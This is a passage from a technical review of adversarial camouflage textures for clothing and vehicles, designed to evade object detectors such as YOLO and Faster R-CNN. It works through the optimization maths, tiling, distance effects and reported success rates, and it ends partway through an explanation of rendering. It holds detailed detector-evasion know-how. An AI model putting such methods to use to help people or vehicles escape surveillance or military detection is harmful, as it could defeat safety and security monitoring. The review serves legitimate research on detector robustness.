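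Hu and colleagues' results partly support the objection. They made AdvCaT patterns in several colour schemes, and every one evaded Faster R-CNN in more than 97% of rendered images. At least against that detector, the designer could choose the colours with almost no loss of effectiveness. However, AdvCaT became more effective when Hu and colleagues let the arrangement of the colours depart further from typical camouflage.

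Comparing different methods gives only limited evidence about whether looking natural makes a pattern less effective. AdvCaT is both more natural and more effective than AdvTexture against Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.1, while NatPatch is more natural but less effective than the patch of Thys and colleagues. But these patterns also differ in how their designers modelled the body and the cloth, so a better method can easily hide the effectiveness lost to a stricter style.

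In the car study, Li and colleagues found that more natural pictures generally went with weaker attacks, with some exceptions. They measured attack strength on an image classifier, not a detector. They also tried to improve DAS by adding their network's naturalness score to its optimization objective. Eleven new raters scored the result 19% higher for naturalness than the original, and the attack became 3% stronger. So the original DAS pattern had not reached the point where naturalness and strength must be traded against each other, and a designer who has not reached that point can improve both. Even the improved versions scored only around 2.5 out of 5 for naturalness.

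Making a texture look natural probably weakens its adversarial effect more when the texture has to work in a wider range of conditions, as the results of Athalye and colleagues suggest. The loss should also depend on what "natural" means. A designer who can use any four-colour camouflage has an enormous choice of textures, but one who has to match a particular lawn is limited mostly to low-contrast greens.

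AdvTiles also has a camouflage style and evaded YOLOv5 far more often than AdvCaT did, so having people rate how natural it looks could be a useful test. Wang and colleagues say that it preserves "a natural camouflage appearance", but the main text of their paper reports only detector performance, not human ratings. If people rated AdvTiles as highly as AdvCaT, that would suggest AdvCaT had unnecessarily given up some of its ability to evade detectors. If they rated it lower, some of its advantage in evading the detector may have come from looking less like camouflage.

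## How a pattern is kept within a natural style

A designer can put a hard limit on a texture's appearance by letting the optimizer adjust only the settings of a program that draws camouflage, so that every result is some kind of camouflage. Most published methods combine such a limit with penalties, and the balance between them determines how much the designer can guarantee about the finished print.

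### AdvCaT's coloured points

AdvCaT uses a short list of colours that Hu and colleagues fix before optimization. They noticed that in ordinary digital camouflage, pixels of the same colour clump into roughly polygonal patches. A Voronoi diagram is a simple way to draw such patches. It assigns every location on a plane to the nearest of a set of scattered points. If each point has a colour, the diagram becomes a map of coloured polygons, and moving the points changes the polygons' shapes.

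An optimizer can't work on that map directly. Moving a point very slightly leaves almost every pixel as it was and flips a few from one colour to another, so there is no gradual change for calculus to follow. Hu and colleagues therefore give each pixel a probability for each colour:

$$w_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

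Here $x$ is the pixel's position, $b_{ij}$ is the position of the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, and $N_P$ is the number of control points per colour. The smoothing radius $\alpha$ sets how slowly a point's influence fades with distance.

Suppose there are only two colours with one control point each, and a pixel lies at distance 2 from the green point and 3 from the brown one. Then

$$p_{\text{green}}=\frac{e^{-2/\alpha}}{e^{-2/\alpha}+e^{-3/\alpha}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

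which is 0.73 for a smoothing radius of 1 and 0.99 for a radius of 0.2. The smaller the radius, the closer the result comes to an ordinary Voronoi diagram. When a colour has several control points, their weights add up. Three brown points at distance 3 would outweigh the green point at a radius of 1, where the probability of green falls to 0.48, but not at 0.2, where it is still 0.98.

The optimizer could also crowd the control points together and produce tiny polygons. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues add a "concentration loss", which despite its name spreads the points out:

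$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j<k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_{ij}-b_{ik}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two points of the same colour add 1 to the loss if they coincide, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, and 0.02 at twice that distance. Points of different colours don't affect each other, so a green point can be right next to a brown one.

### From probabilities to solid colours

Camouflage consists of solid colours. Mixing 73% green with 27% brown would give a murky shade that isn't in the palette, so the generator has to pick one colour for each pixel while still giving the optimizer a gradient. Hu and colleagues use a method called Gumbel-softmax. For each pixel and each colour $i$, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it to $g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$. The pixel gets the colour with the largest value of $g_i+\ln p_i$, so each colour is picked with exactly its probability $p_i$.

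Picking the largest value is still a sudden jump, so during training a softer version replaces it:

$$c(x)=\sum_i c_i\cdot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{g_i+\ln p_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th colour of the palette, and the softmax turns the values into shares that add up to 1. In the example with a radius of 1, suppose the random numbers are 0.3 for green and 0.8 for brown. The values are then −0.50 for green and 0.19 for brown, so brown wins even though green was more likely. At the temperature Hu and colleagues use in training, $\tau=0.3$, the pixel is 91% brown and 9% green. For testing and printing, they make it entirely brown.

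### What lambda does

If the random numbers stayed fixed, the optimizer could only move the control points. Hu and colleagues wanted to give it more freedom, so they let it adjust the random numbers too:

$$u_i=(1-\lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fix}}+\lambda\,u_i^{\text{train}}$$

The first part is fixed, and the optimizer can set the second part anywhere between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the optimizer has no influence on the draw. At $\lambda=1$ it can push any $u_i$ to 0 or 1 and so give any pixel any colour in the palette, regardless of the polygons.

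In the two-colour example, at the intermediate value $\lambda=0.7$, the optimizer can always turn a pixel brown if its probability of being green is 0.73. If that probability is 0.99, it can do so for only about one pixel in twenty, because the fixed part of the random numbers usually prevents the change. The optimizer can therefore redraw the borders between patches almost freely, but the insides of the patches stay mostly solid.

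Hu and colleagues made AdvCaT more effective by raising $\lambda$, but this also made it look less like camouflage. At $\lambda = 1$ the pattern looked "somehow strange", and they chose 0.7 as a compromise, apparently by eye. Their 93 raters saw only one AdvCaT shirt, so the ratings don't show how much better the pattern would have looked at a lower value.

### AdvTiles and its 76 tiles

Wang and colleagues object that a limited number of control points can't shape the fine detail within a patch. Their AdvTiles, from August 2026, builds the cloth from 76 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide. Every tile is a small piece of camouflage in preset colours. The optimizer controls where the coloured regions lie, how large they are, how wavy their outlines are and how sharply one colour changes to the next. Each edge of a tile has a label, and two tiles fit together if the labels on their touching edges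 match, as in dominoes.

The optimizer also chooses which tile goes into each cell of a grid. AdvCaT could train on slightly blended colours, but blended tiles would look like a double exposure. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a "straight-through" selection. Suppose that in one cell, three tiles have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The texture contains only the most probable tile, but the derivatives are computed as if the cell held a 50/30/20 mixture. In symbols,

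$$\hat H=\text{sg}(H-P)+P$$

where $P$ holds the probabilities, $H$ has a 1 for the chosen tile and 0 for the others, and "sg" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. The value of $\hat H$ is therefore $H$, while its derivative is that of $P$. The detector always receives whole tiles, but the derivatives are only approximately right.

Three penalties keep the arrangement looking like one continuous print:

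- The edge loss falls as neighbouring cells give more probability to tiles whose edges match.
- The seam loss is the average colour difference between touching pixels on either side of a tile border.
- The diversity loss is 0 if the optimizer uses all 76 tiles equally and 1 if it uses the same tile everywhere. Using only half of them, equally often, would cost 0.16.

The edge loss encourages adjacent tiles to match but doesn't force them to, although Wang and colleagues write that they "must have matching keys". They give the detector's confidence a weight of 1, the edge and diversity losses 0.5 each, and the seam loss 0.3. If a matching border counts as 1 and a mismatched one as 0, mismatches on a tenth of all borders would add 0.05 to the total loss. As written, their formula sums the detector's confidence over all images, so those mismatches would reduce the total loss if they lowered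 that sum by more than 0.05.

They also chose the size and number of the tiles by success rate and training time, without any measure of appearance. The success rate peaked at about 94% for 64-pixel tiles, and using more than 76 tiles brought no improvement. At nine metres, AdvTiles still evaded YOLOv5 in 60.8% of rendered images, while AdvCaT did worse than random camouflage. The tiles may not explain all of that lead, since Wang and colleagues also trained AdvTiles with a newer rendering method and in varied weather and light.

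### Smoothness and palette losses on cars

Most designers of car textures have optimized the pixels directly and relied on penalties. ACTIVE, an earlier texture for whole cars, used a smoothness loss to look more natural, according to *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Such a loss adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels over the whole texture, whereas the seam loss does so only along the borders of tiles. A black-and-white chequerboard of 100 by 100 single pixels has 19,800 places where black touches white. The same grid with a black left half and a white right half has only 100. The loss therefore removes speckle and favours large shapes, but it takes no account of which shapes or colours people are used to, so it would barely penalise broad bands of pink and turquoise.

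A palette loss penalizes the distance between each colour in the texture and the nearest colour on a preset list. Randomly scattered pixels of olive, brown and black would satisfy it perfectly if those colours were on the list. A smoothness loss penalizes that kind of noise but allows wide bands of pink. Using both losses discourages both patterns, but large blotches of listed colours may still not look like anything a car owner would choose.

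The smoothness loss doesn't seem to have made ACTIVE's camouflage look very natural. When Lyu and colleagues asked 45 people to rate cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural), the car with ACTIVE's camouflage averaged 1.84 and an ordinary car averaged 4.68.

### CNCA: camouflage from a text prompt

Lyu and colleagues argue that penalties fail because the optimization includes no information about what natural images look like. Their method, CNCA, gets this information from Stable Diffusion, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits a text prompt.

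The designer types a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti", and a text encoder converts it to a list of numbers. Lyu and colleagues append a second list, the adversarial feature, and feed both to the image generator, whose output becomes the car's texture. A renderer places the car in scenes from the CARLA simulator, and the optimizer adjusts the adversarial feature, rather than the pixels themselves, to lower YOLOv3's score for the car. After each step, the program clips every number in the feature to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ (a different $\tau$ from the temperature in AdvCaT), so that the prompt keeps most of its influence on the texture.

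They also rearranged the car's UV map so that neighbouring parts of the bodywork lie next to each other in the flat image where possible. Otherwise a shape that looks natural in the flat image could be split up on the car.

The main test of CNCA used the prompt "colorful camouflage". Averaged over six detectors, CNCA lowered AP@0.5 from 0.779 for an ordinary car to 0.495, compared with 0.504 for ACTIVE and 0.678 for a random pattern. CNCA's naturalness rating of 2.84 was a full point above ACTIVE's, so looking more natural didn't weaken the attack in this comparison. The rating was still nearly two points below the ordinary car's. On a 1:12 model car, CNCA lowered YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 0.705 to 0.363, but this test compared it only with plain paint.

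Against YOLOv3, the AP@0.5 varied somewhat with the prompt, from 0.479 for the yellow and black graffiti to 0.561 for zebra stripes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that prompts describing natural objects give weaker attacks than abstract ones. This is based on only three prompts of each kind, and a snake-skin texture, at 0.486, did about as well as the colourful camouflage.

They varied the limit $\tau$ for the yellow and black graffiti and asked people to rank the five textures by how natural they looked and how well they fitted the prompt:

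| Limit on the adversarial feature | AP@0.5 (lower is a stronger attack) | Average rank (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the attack stronger and the texture less natural. Above 0.5 the texture looks even worse and the attack gets weaker, so the trade-off that Lyu and colleagues see in these figures holds only up to 0.5. A looser limit still allows every texture that a tighter one allows, so the strong textures were available and the optimizer presumably failed to find them. Lyu and colleagues publish the score for a limit of 1 elsewhere for this prompt, even though 0.5 did better here on both counts. They acknowledge that somebody has to tune the limit by hand for every prompt.

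### Repainting vehicles in photographs

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues repaint vehicles in existing photographs without using a 3D model. They also use Stable Diffusion, but steer it with ControlNet, an added network that takes the vehicle's outline, its pattern of light and dark, and a sample of the style to copy. Two of the researchers work at the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the project.

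The image-level strategy takes the sample from the strip of background just around the vehicle. A moving vehicle would then need constant repainting, so the scene-level strategy instead copies something typical of the kind of place, such as water for boats on a lake or trees for cars in a car park.

The network is trained in two stages. In the first, which doesn't use a detector, a structure loss keeps the vehicle's lightness close to the original, and a style loss brings its average visual features closer to those of the sample. The second stage adds a loss that falls when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. Without a further restriction, the network started to shift the colours in ways that barely affected the style loss, so a colour-consistency loss keeps them close to those from the first stage.

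On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the image-level strategy lowered Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 from 85.6% to 15.0%, and the scene-level strategy lowered it to 16.6%. Restyling the vehicles without optimizing against the detector is a useful control. It lowered AP@0.5 to between 65% and 67%, so about 20 points of the 70-point drop come from the vehicles' unusual colours and textures.

The structure loss restricts the choice of paint because lightness depends on the paint as well as on shadows and the shape of the bodywork. A white van can hardly become dark green, for example. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these influences and doesn't model 3D shape or changes of viewpoint. It produces a repainted view of only one side of a vehicle, which isn't enough to cover a whole car. The colours also work in other places, at least in edited photographs. When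 Fang and colleagues pasted scene-level vehicles into new backgrounds of the same type, the AP@0.5 was 38.2%, compared with 99.5% for the unaltered vehicles.

To test the method physically, they 3D-printed car models and small scenes 180 millimetres long in matte plastic, projected the edited photographs onto them in a nearly dark room, and took pictures with a phone held close to the projector. They report a 100% success rate on 15 images, nine of them aerial views and six ordinary photographs. A method with a true success rate of 82% would still succeed on all 15 about one time in 20.

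The high confidence thresholds also helped the attack succeed. A vehicle counted as detected only if its confidence was above 0.948 in the aerial views or 0.806 in the others, the values that had worked best on ordinary test images. Fang and colleagues report confidences below 0.55 for the scene-level aerial views and below 0.71 for the image-level ground views, so some of those vehicles might have counted as detected at the common threshold of 0.5. The test shows that the effect can survive projection and a phone camera, but the result could be quite different in daylight, with real paint and from another angle.

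### VFACamou: clothing in the colours of the terrain

VFACamou, which Yan and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to hide people from drones. Like CNCA, it generates the texture with a diffusion model, for example from the prompt "trunk", but it also penalizes colours that don't suit the terrain:

$$L_{\text{color}}=\sum_k w_k\,\min\lVert C_{\text{tex}}-C_k\rVert^2$$

Here $C_{\text{tex}}$ is a colour in the texture, and the $C_k$ are preset military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. The weights $w_k$ depend on where the wearer will be. Because the formula uses the smallest distance, different parts of the garment can match different colours. A second penalty measures how much the colours vary within small windows and pushes this variation towards a target, so that the pattern is neither flat nor too busy.

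As Yan and colleagues write the loss, it compares the garment with the preset colours, not with the background. The background can affect the loss only through the weights, although they describe the result as adapting to the environment. They also estimate the strength, direction and colour of the light in each background photograph and light the rendered person to match. This makes the training images more realistic but doesn't bring the garment's own colours closer to the scene's.

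The two penalties raised the computed colour similarity with the surroundings from 64.2% to 75.3%. Whether a person would notice an 11-point difference is unclear. Yan and colleagues give no success rate without the penalties, so how much they weaken the attack, if at all, is unknown.

VFACamou evaded Faster R-CNN in 93.0% of rendered images, compared with 43.3% for UV-Attack, the next best method. The version made against YOLOv8 had a much smaller lead, 66.9% to 58.4%. Much of the success against Faster R-CNN came from training with people at several sizes. Without this, the rate was 59.0%. The comparison did not include ordinary camouflage, and the simulated cameras were angled down by only 2 to 18 degrees, which is low for a drone.

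### The ugliest pattern each method allows

One way to compare these constraints is to ask how bad a pattern could look without breaking the rules.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Only encouraged | An ugly pattern it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | The palette and part of the random numbers | Well-spaced control points | Patches with ragged, speckled borders |
| AdvTiles | The preset colours and the way each tile is drawn | Matching edges and varied tiles | A visible grid of mismatched squares |
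| Smoothness loss | Nothing | Few abrupt changes | Broad pink and turquoise bands |
| Palette loss | Nothing | Colours near the preset ones | Static in army colours |
| CNCA | The prompt and the limit on the adversarial feature | Nothing further | A picture that no longer fits the prompt |
| Fang and colleagues | Everything outside the vehicle | The vehicle's lightness, style and colours | A mottled car that matches nothing nearby |
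| VFACamou | The use of an image generator | Military colours and moderate contrast | Odd shapes in roughly suitable colours |

AdvCaT controls colour most strictly, since none of its settings can put a colour outside the palette into the final design. AdvTiles is nearly as strict, although soft transitions between regions can create intermediate shades. But limiting the colours doesn't ensure that a pattern looks natural. Hu and colleagues thought the $\lambda=1$ version of AdvCaT looked strange, even though it used only colours from its camouflage palette.

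## Repeating patterns that work from any angle

Hu and colleagues wanted any piece of AdvTexture to work by itself, and they came close by optimizing a single unit that repeats over the whole cloth.

### The third of a shirt that matters

Suppose the wearer's torso is an upright cylinder 96 centimetres around. A distant camera captures at most half of it, and the edges of that half face so far sideways that they take up little of the image. The strip of cloth within 60 degrees on either side of the camera's direction is 32 centimetres wide, a third of the shirt's circumference, but it fills 87% of the torso's width in the image. When the wearer turns, a different 32-centimetre strip faces the camera, and an arm or a bag may hide part of it.

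The designer could repeat a unit so small that every such strip contains a whole copy. That is certain only if the strip is at least twice as wide as the unit, which limits the unit to 16 centimetres. Hu and colleagues asked for more, namely that every crop of the cloth be adversarial, even one that cuts through a copy:

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[s(\text{crop}_w(T))\big]$$

Here $w$ is the position of the crop and $s$ is the detector's confidence when that crop is on a person. This is Expectation over Transformation (EoT) with the crop's position as one of the random changes.

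### A generator for cloth of any size

Hu and colleagues pasted flat crops onto photographs of people. They decided against a 3D model of the body because they thought rendering could not yet reproduce how clothes naturally deform.

Hu and colleagues began by training a neural network to turn a grid of random numbers into a pattern. The AdvTexture generator is fully convolutional, so every layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the layer before, using the same weights everywhere. A larger grid therefore produces a larger pattern, whereas many image generators can produce only one size because their first layer ties each input number to fixed places in the output. They also proved that, edges aside, crops of the same size follow the same probability distribution wherever they lie in the pattern. This let them train on squares 324 pixels wide, made from grids of 9 by 9 cells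 with 128 numbers in each cell, and still generate a pattern large enough for a dress.

At each training step, the program generates patterns, randomly changes their size, brightness and contrast, bends them slightly, and pastes them onto people in photographs. It then gives each pattern $p$ a score:

$$U(p)=\frac{1}{\beta}\big(c(p)+\alpha\,\text{TV}(p)\big)$$

where $c$ is the detector's average confidence, $\text{TV}$ is a smoothness loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Ideally the generator would produce each pattern with a probability proportional to $e^{-U}$, so that a pattern with a score lower by 1 would appear 2.7 times as often. Hu and colleagues show that approaching this ideal amounts to minimizing

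$$\mathbb{E}[U(p)]-I(p;z)$$

The second term is the mutual information between the pattern and the random numbers $z$ that produced it, which measures how much the pattern reveals about those numbers. Without it, the generator could reach a low score by drawing the same strong pattern every time. A second network estimates this term during training.

### Toroidal cropping

Some random numbers fed to the generator produce more effective cloth than others, so Hu and colleagues then froze the generator and searched for the best ones. A dress would need a very large grid of numbers, which is hard to optimize, so they optimized a small grid and repeated it.

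Repetition creates joins where the right edge of one copy meets the left edge of the next. To include these joins in the optimization, Hu and colleagues used toroidal cropping. Take a row of eight columns, A to H, and cut a window eight columns wide. If the window starts at F, it reaches the end of the row at H and continues from A, which gives FGHABCDE. With the columns numbered from 0 to 7, position $k$ of a window that starts at column $s$ holds column

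$$(s+k)\bmod 8$$

so starting at F, which is number 5, gives 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Seven of the eight possible starting points put H next to A inside the window. Ordinary cropping never does, although the two columns meet in every repeat of the finished cloth. The rows wrap from bottom to top in the same way. Joining both pairs of edges would turn a flexible square into the surface of a doughnut, or torus, which gives the technique its name.

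AdvTexture repeats the generator's input numbers rather than the pixels. The repeating unit is 4 by 4 cells and the cropped window is 9 by 9, so a row ABCD cropped starting at C gives CDABCDABC. Every window contains at least one whole copy of the unit, and the generator's convolutions blend neighbouring cells so that the joins don't appear as hard edges.

To find out what each part of the method contributed, Hu and colleagues pasted randomly cut pieces of several versions onto test photographs and measured YOLOv2's average precision, where lower means a stronger attack:

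| How the pattern was made | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Generator, then a search with wrapping (AdvTexture) | 0.362 |
| Generator with random numbers, no search | 0.470 |
| Pixels optimized directly, 300-pixel unit with wrapping | 0.664 |
| Pixels optimized directly, 300-pixel sheet without wrapping | 0.606 |
| Pixels optimized directly, 900-pixel sheet without wrapping | 0.855 |

Most of the improvement comes from the generator. Wrapping made the directly optimized pattern slightly weaker, presumably because the pattern also has to work across the joins, but the unwrapped sheet can't cover a larger garment. Optimizing a bigger sheet did badly. A 150-pixel training crop covers a quarter of the small sheet but a thirty-sixth of the large one, so each part of the large sheet gets, on average, a ninth as much training.

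### AdvTexture on dresses, T-shirts and skirts

Hu and colleagues had AdvTexture printed on polyester and tailored into clothes. In tests with people turning around two metres from the camera, the success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. The skirt leaves the upper body in ordinary clothes, and the texture has to cover enough of the person even if every crop of the cloth is adversarial.

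They also made T-shirts against three other detectors. Averaged over indoor and outdoor videos, the success rates were 74% for YOLOv2, 70% for YOLOv3, 93% for Faster R-CNN and 86% for Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. Random colours succeeded 9% of the time against YOLOv2 and 0% against the others. These tests used an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the later AdvCaT tests showed how much that threshold inflates AdvTexture's success rate against Faster R-CNN.

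The YOLOv3 result also depended on halving the size of the video frames before running the detector. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small boxes, and the medium branch produced 63% of the boxes on the training photographs. Hu and colleagues suspected that their pattern mainly attacked this branch, and the people in their videos appeared too large for it. A surveillance operator wouldn't shrink the frames to help the wearer, so the 70% applies only to people who appear about half as large as those in the original videos.

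### Single and tiled patterns in 2026

In the rendered tests by Wang and colleagues, tiling also raised the success rates of NatPatch and AdvTexture against YOLOv5. These are the rates for all five patterns, with the patch of Thys and colleagues listed as AdvPatch:

| Pattern | Original ASR | Tiled ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
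| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Random camouflage scored 12.8%, so the single AdvPatch did no better than an unoptimized suit. Tiling raised AdvTexture's score the most, from 39.1% to 96.9%, but the untiled score is hardly a fair baseline because Hu and colleagues designed the pattern to cover the whole garment. The tiled version is closer to its intended use. AdvTiles scored 97.5%, which is 0.6 points higher, but the stated margin on AdvTexture's result is 1.3 points. This test therefore doesn't show that AdvTiles evades YOLOv5 better than AdvTexture, which dates from 2022.

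The precision figures also suggest that tiled AdvTexture did more than make the boxes fit badly. They imply about 18 false boxes per thousand people, roughly as many as for random camouflage. Badly fitting boxes count as false, so there would have been hundreds if YOLOv5 had drawn confident but badly fitting boxes around most wearers.

Tiling had looked much less promising in 2022. When Hu and colleagues cut pieces from a sheet of tiled AdvPatch, each piece was apparently the size of one copy, so almost none contained a whole copy. A shirt and trousers have room for several, which may explain part of the difference. But even on real T-shirts in 2022, the tiled patches stayed below 50% at almost every angle, so the different detector and the use of rendered images probably matter too. Separating the effect of repetition from that of covering more cloth would require testing one copy enlarged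 to fill the whole outfit.

### Does repetition look unnatural?

In their slides for AdvCaT, Hu and colleagues describe earlier adversarial textures as "conspicuous to humans". The usual objection to tiling is that it can leave a T-shirt covered in dogs' heads.

Most printed cloth repeats, and people don't find polka dots or tartan suspicious for repeating. Repetition looks odd mainly when people expect to see something only once, such as a large face. AdvTexture's very low naturalness ratings don't show whether repetition is the problem, because its colours and shapes are unusual even within a single repeat of the pattern.

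A fairer test would compare repeating and non-repeating cloth from the same generator. The version without the search makes non-repeating cloth by using new random numbers for every part of the sheet. Its average precision of 0.470, compared with 0.362 for the repeating version, suggests roughly how much weaker the attack would be without repetition. If people rated the two equally natural, the designer might as well repeat the pattern. AdvTiles is a compromise, because it reuses 76 small tiles but can arrange them differently in each part of the garment.

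People tend to see a very small repeating unit as a texture and may not notice that it repeats, but small details are the first to disappear as the wearer moves away from the camera.

### What distance does to the pattern

For a simple camera, the width of an object in the picture is

$$\text{width in pixels}=\frac{\text{focal length in pixels}\times\text{real width}}{\text{distance}}$$

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a repeating unit 20 centimetres wide spans 67 pixels at 3 metres and 22 at 9 metres. Each pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels, so the unit can show at most 11 pairs at 9 metres. Any finer detail merges into an average colour. Software often shrinks the picture before detection. Reducing a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416 leaves the unit with 14 pixels at 3 metres and 5 at 9 metres.

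A larger unit would help, but it would have to be 60 centimetres wide to span 67 pixels at 9 metres. That is almost twice the width of the 32-centimetre strip that mostly determines what the camera records, so the camera would not get a good view of a whole copy from any direction. The designer wants a unit small enough to fit into any view at close range, but it needs to be larger for the camera to resolve it from far away.

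AdvTexture's success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. AdvTiles lasted longer in the rendered tests by Wang and colleagues against YOLOv5:

| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.6 |

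The raw rate falls by about a third, but the advantage over random camouflage falls by nearly two thirds, because YOLOv5 misses more people in ordinary camouflage as they get smaller.

Direction made much less difference. AdvTiles scored between 95% and 100% at all six horizontal angles tested. Raising the camera from 5 to 30 degrees lowered the rate from 98.8% to 88.9%. These figures are all far above the 60.8% at nine metres, so the camera was probably closer in the angle tests. These results don't show that AdvTiles works from every side at long range.

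These tests appear to compare AdvTiles with the original versions of the rival patterns, not the tiled ones. AdvTexture, for example, scores about 40% at nine metres, close to its overall rate before tiling. AdvTiles' large lead at nine metres is therefore over patterns that lack its full coverage, and its lead over their tiled versions could be much smaller.

### Designing for 4 to 40 metres

In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why patterns fail at long range. First, designers usually simulate distance just by shrinking the pattern, which gives the wrong colours and blur. Second, the broad shapes that work close up may not work far away.

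They deal with the wrong colours and blur by converting each close-up image into a distant one in three steps. The first adds the effect of the air, which mixes the colour of the sky into the colour of the object:

$$C_d=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}+C_{\text{sky}}\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ measures how hazy the air is. The second blurs and shrinks the image as a camera's filter and sensor would. The third imitates the camera's automatic changes to sharpness, contrast and colour. Cheng and colleagues fitted the converter to photographs of 45 printed images, taken at seven distances on five days. On new images, its error stayed at about 0.11 at all distances, while the error from simple shrinking rose to 0.16 at the far end.

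The air may be the least convincing part of the explanation. At a visibility of 20 kilometres, $\beta$ is about 0.0002 per metre, so 40 metres of air should change the colours by less than 1%. The fitted formula may also be correcting for something else, such as glare in the lens.

To make the pattern work both up close and far away, Cheng and colleagues first optimize mainly for long distances, which sets the broad shapes. They then optimize mainly for short distances while penalizing changes to a blurred copy of the pattern, so that most of the later changes go into fine detail. They also use smaller crops for the close-up images, which makes it harder for those images to alter the overall design.

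They tested this on a printed sheet, 72 by 50 centimetres, held by people standing 3.5 to 41 metres from a phone camera. It evaded YOLOv5 in 74% of images on average. Without the special treatment of near and far, the rate was 65%, and removing the distance converter as well lowered it to 22%. A more accurate simulation therefore helped, at least in this test. Making the random colour changes and noise of ordinary EoT three or ten times stronger reduced the 22% to 10% and 8% respectively.

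For clothing, Cheng and colleagues added toroidal cropping. Their shirt and trousers evaded YOLOv5 in 76% of images from the front and back and 61% from the side. Clothes made with an older method, which directly optimizes a wrapping pattern without the new techniques, scored 37% and 46% respectively, and random and ordinary clothes scored close to zero. They chose this older method for comparison because it worked better against YOLOv5 than the version with a generator. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite with YOLOv2, so the generator's advantage may depend on the detector.

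Lowering the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the new clothing's success rate from 76% to 39%. According to Cheng and colleagues, the pattern contains small human-like figures, and YOLOv5 sometimes drew boxes around those instead of the wearer. They point out that the detector has still missed the wearer, but an alarm would still go off. Versions made against two other detectors, with shapes resembling doughnuts and teddy bears' noses, lost only three or four percentage points.

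Despite the "full distance" label, the sheet was also weakest at close range, where a camera in a shop or corridor would film people. In a further test at distances that Cheng and colleagues had not used in the optimization, the held sheet evaded YOLOv5 in 93% to 98% of images between 15 and 28 metres, but in only 39% at 5 metres and 41% at 9 metres. It evaded detection in every image at 50 metres, but at that distance YOLOv5 missed people without any sheet 98% of the time.

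Zhu, Li and colleagues took up the problem of range again in 2026 with *RFA-Tex*, which they call a "range-flexible adaptive" texture. Wang and colleagues list it among methods that spread a pattern over larger areas of clothing, but they did not test it in their experiments from three to nine metres, so there is no direct comparison with AdvTiles at those distances.

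## How a detector's error reaches a painted surface

Hu and colleagues trained AdvTexture without 3D graphics, by pasting flat crops of cloth onto photographs. But to cover a car's bonnet, doors and roof, a designer has to know where each part of the flat texture appears in a picture taken from any direction. A differentiable renderer computes this, and also runs the calculation in reverse so that the designer can turn the detector's response to the picture into a correction to the paint.

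### One pixel, from the camera to the paint

The computer represents the car as a mesh, a shell of thousands of flat triangles joined at their corners. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) describes two stages of drawing it. The program first works out where each corner falls in the picture, given the camera's position and direction. It then finds the nearest triangle covering the centre of each pixel, a step called rasterization. This is the same triangle that a straight line, or ray, from the camera through the centre of the pixel would meet first.

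Suppose the ray meets a triangle on the driver's door. Barycentric coordinates give the exact spot as three weights that add up to 1, one for each corner. A spot at a corner has weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the middle of the triangle has a third for each. Let the weights here be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the UV map place the three corners at columns and rows (100, 200), (108, 201) and (100, 210) of the flat texture. The same weights then give the spot's position in the texture:

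$$u=0.5\times100+0.3\times108+0.2\times100=102.4$$
$$v=0.5\times200+0.3\times201+0.2\times210=202.3$$

This position lies between four texture points, in columns 102 and 103 and rows 202 and 203. Bilinear interpolation mixes their colours, giving closer points more weight. The point at (102, 202) gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other three get 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. If the four points have brightnesses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in the same order, the paint at that spot has a brightness of 0.6.

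The renderer then multiplies the paint by a shading factor. Kato and colleagues use a simple one:

$$s=l_a+(n_d\cdot n)\,l_d$$

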